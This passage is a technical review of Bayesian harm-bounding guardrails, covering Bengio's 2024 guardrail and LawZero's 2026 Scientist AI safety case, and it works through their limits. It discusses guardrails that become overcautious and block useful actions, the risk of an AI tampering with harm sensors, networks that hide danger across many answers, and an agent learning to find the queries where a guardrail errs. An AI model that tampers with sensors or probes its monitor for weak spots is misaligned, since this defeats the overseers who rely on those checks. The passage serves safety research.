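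Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to every unprecedented event in the class, including the first cure for a disease, so the theories that protect their agent can also stop it from doing anything new.

The 2024 guardrail has the same problem. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and δ = 0.1, so α must be just under one in ten million. After much learning, the true theory reaches a posterior probability of 50%. A second theory has made the same predictions so far but predicts disaster from the next new action. Because their past predictions match, the data haven't changed the odds between them, and the second theory stays in the set even if its prior was five million times smaller. The guardrail then rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even an arbitrarily large dataset may leave simple theories that wrongly predict harm, and they list overcautiousness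 as an open problem.

A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly objected that a system that must act safely under many possible safety specifications will probably either do nothing or lock the world into some least harmful path. Doing nothing can also be harmful, for example when an aircraft is on fire and needs to land. Comparing each action with inaction helps only partly, because uncertainty about the action still counts against it. Developers who want useful results may then raise α, which made deaths more frequent in the bandit experiment.

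A tight specification may leave a system enough freedom to do a narrow task. A robot that installs solar panels, for example, has no need to influence people's opinions or design new medicines. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. Each demonstration reduces the probability of theories that predicted harm from it. But this helps less with plans that no human would think of or dare to demonstrate, and such plans may be the main reason for building a more capable system.

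Another suggestion is to use partial theories, which Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, compares to the cautious "stories" people tell about what could go wrong. A theory of how a drug affects the liver, for example, need not describe the weather. Partial theories would make the search for the worst case easier, and might remove the need for a positive prior on one complete and correct model of the world. This work has not yet produced a bound based on partial theories, and such a bound would also have to limit how many frightening stories count as plausible.

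Some theories that seem paranoid are worth keeping. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, the data support both equally. If α is small enough, the set probably contains both, so a guardrail that counts tampering as harm can reject the first attempt to tamper with the sensor. Discarding the less probable theory to keep the guardrail from rejecting too many actions could remove this protection.

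### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, a nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, published a safety case for Scientist AI in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The network is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. The dataset distinguishes facts from claims, so "the author wrote that X is true" does not count as "X is true". Training never rewards the network for the consequences of its answers, because such rewards could teach it to pursue hidden goals.

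The same network serves as a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The network estimates a 55% chance that they would, and then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. The system compares this 30% with the risk of harm if it gives no answer, and withholds the answer. Formally, it withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold.

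The network estimates the average over all theories, whereas the guardrail in the 2024 paper searched for the most cautious plausible one. In the example with four theories, its target would be 6.6% rather than 20% or 90%. Using an average avoids much of the paralysis but loses the guarantee that the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio counts confidently wrong predictions of harm among the things that people can't risk from a superintelligent AI. An average can produce such a prediction if the theory that predicts the harm has a low posterior probability.

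The main theorem of the safety case answers a different question, whether training might produce a network that hides danger across many answers. It bounds the probability of a dangerous network by

C × R.

Here R is the highest fraction of dangerous networks at any one level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both are small, but concede that neither can be computed directly in practice.

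They illustrate the argument with a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 wrongly approved messages each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one network answers all the queries, so one flaw in what it learned could cause many of the errors at once, and the real fraction could be far larger.

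The safety case does not solve the problem of continuous hypotheses. Each causal model in it is a program in a countable language and has a positive prior probability. A continuous parameter can then appear only as finitely many digits in a program. If the prior halves with each binary digit, specifying 20 digits makes a theory about a million times less probable. Under the 2024 bound, α would have to shrink by the same factor.

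Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a similar answer to the possibility that the true theory is missing. Their safety case requires at least one correct model in the class, which they support by noting that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior's predictions, not by what happens. They acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that a long series of individually acceptable answers doesn't add up to an unacceptable risk.

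The check can also allow for errors in the learned estimator. If the limit on the probability of harm is 5% and the network's estimate is within 2 percentage points of the ideal posterior, the system can accept only estimates below 3%. Bengio expects such errors to shrink as computing power grows, even without more data, so a more powerful system could be safer. But the safety case assumes this convergence and leaves measuring the remaining error to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

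Even if the network converges as assumed, it could still be badly wrong on rare queries. This may be acceptable when queries come from ordinary users, but an AI agent that proposes actions to the guardrail might learn to find those queries. Bengio and colleagues raised this danger in 2024, and the 2026 safety case does not cover adversarial queries.
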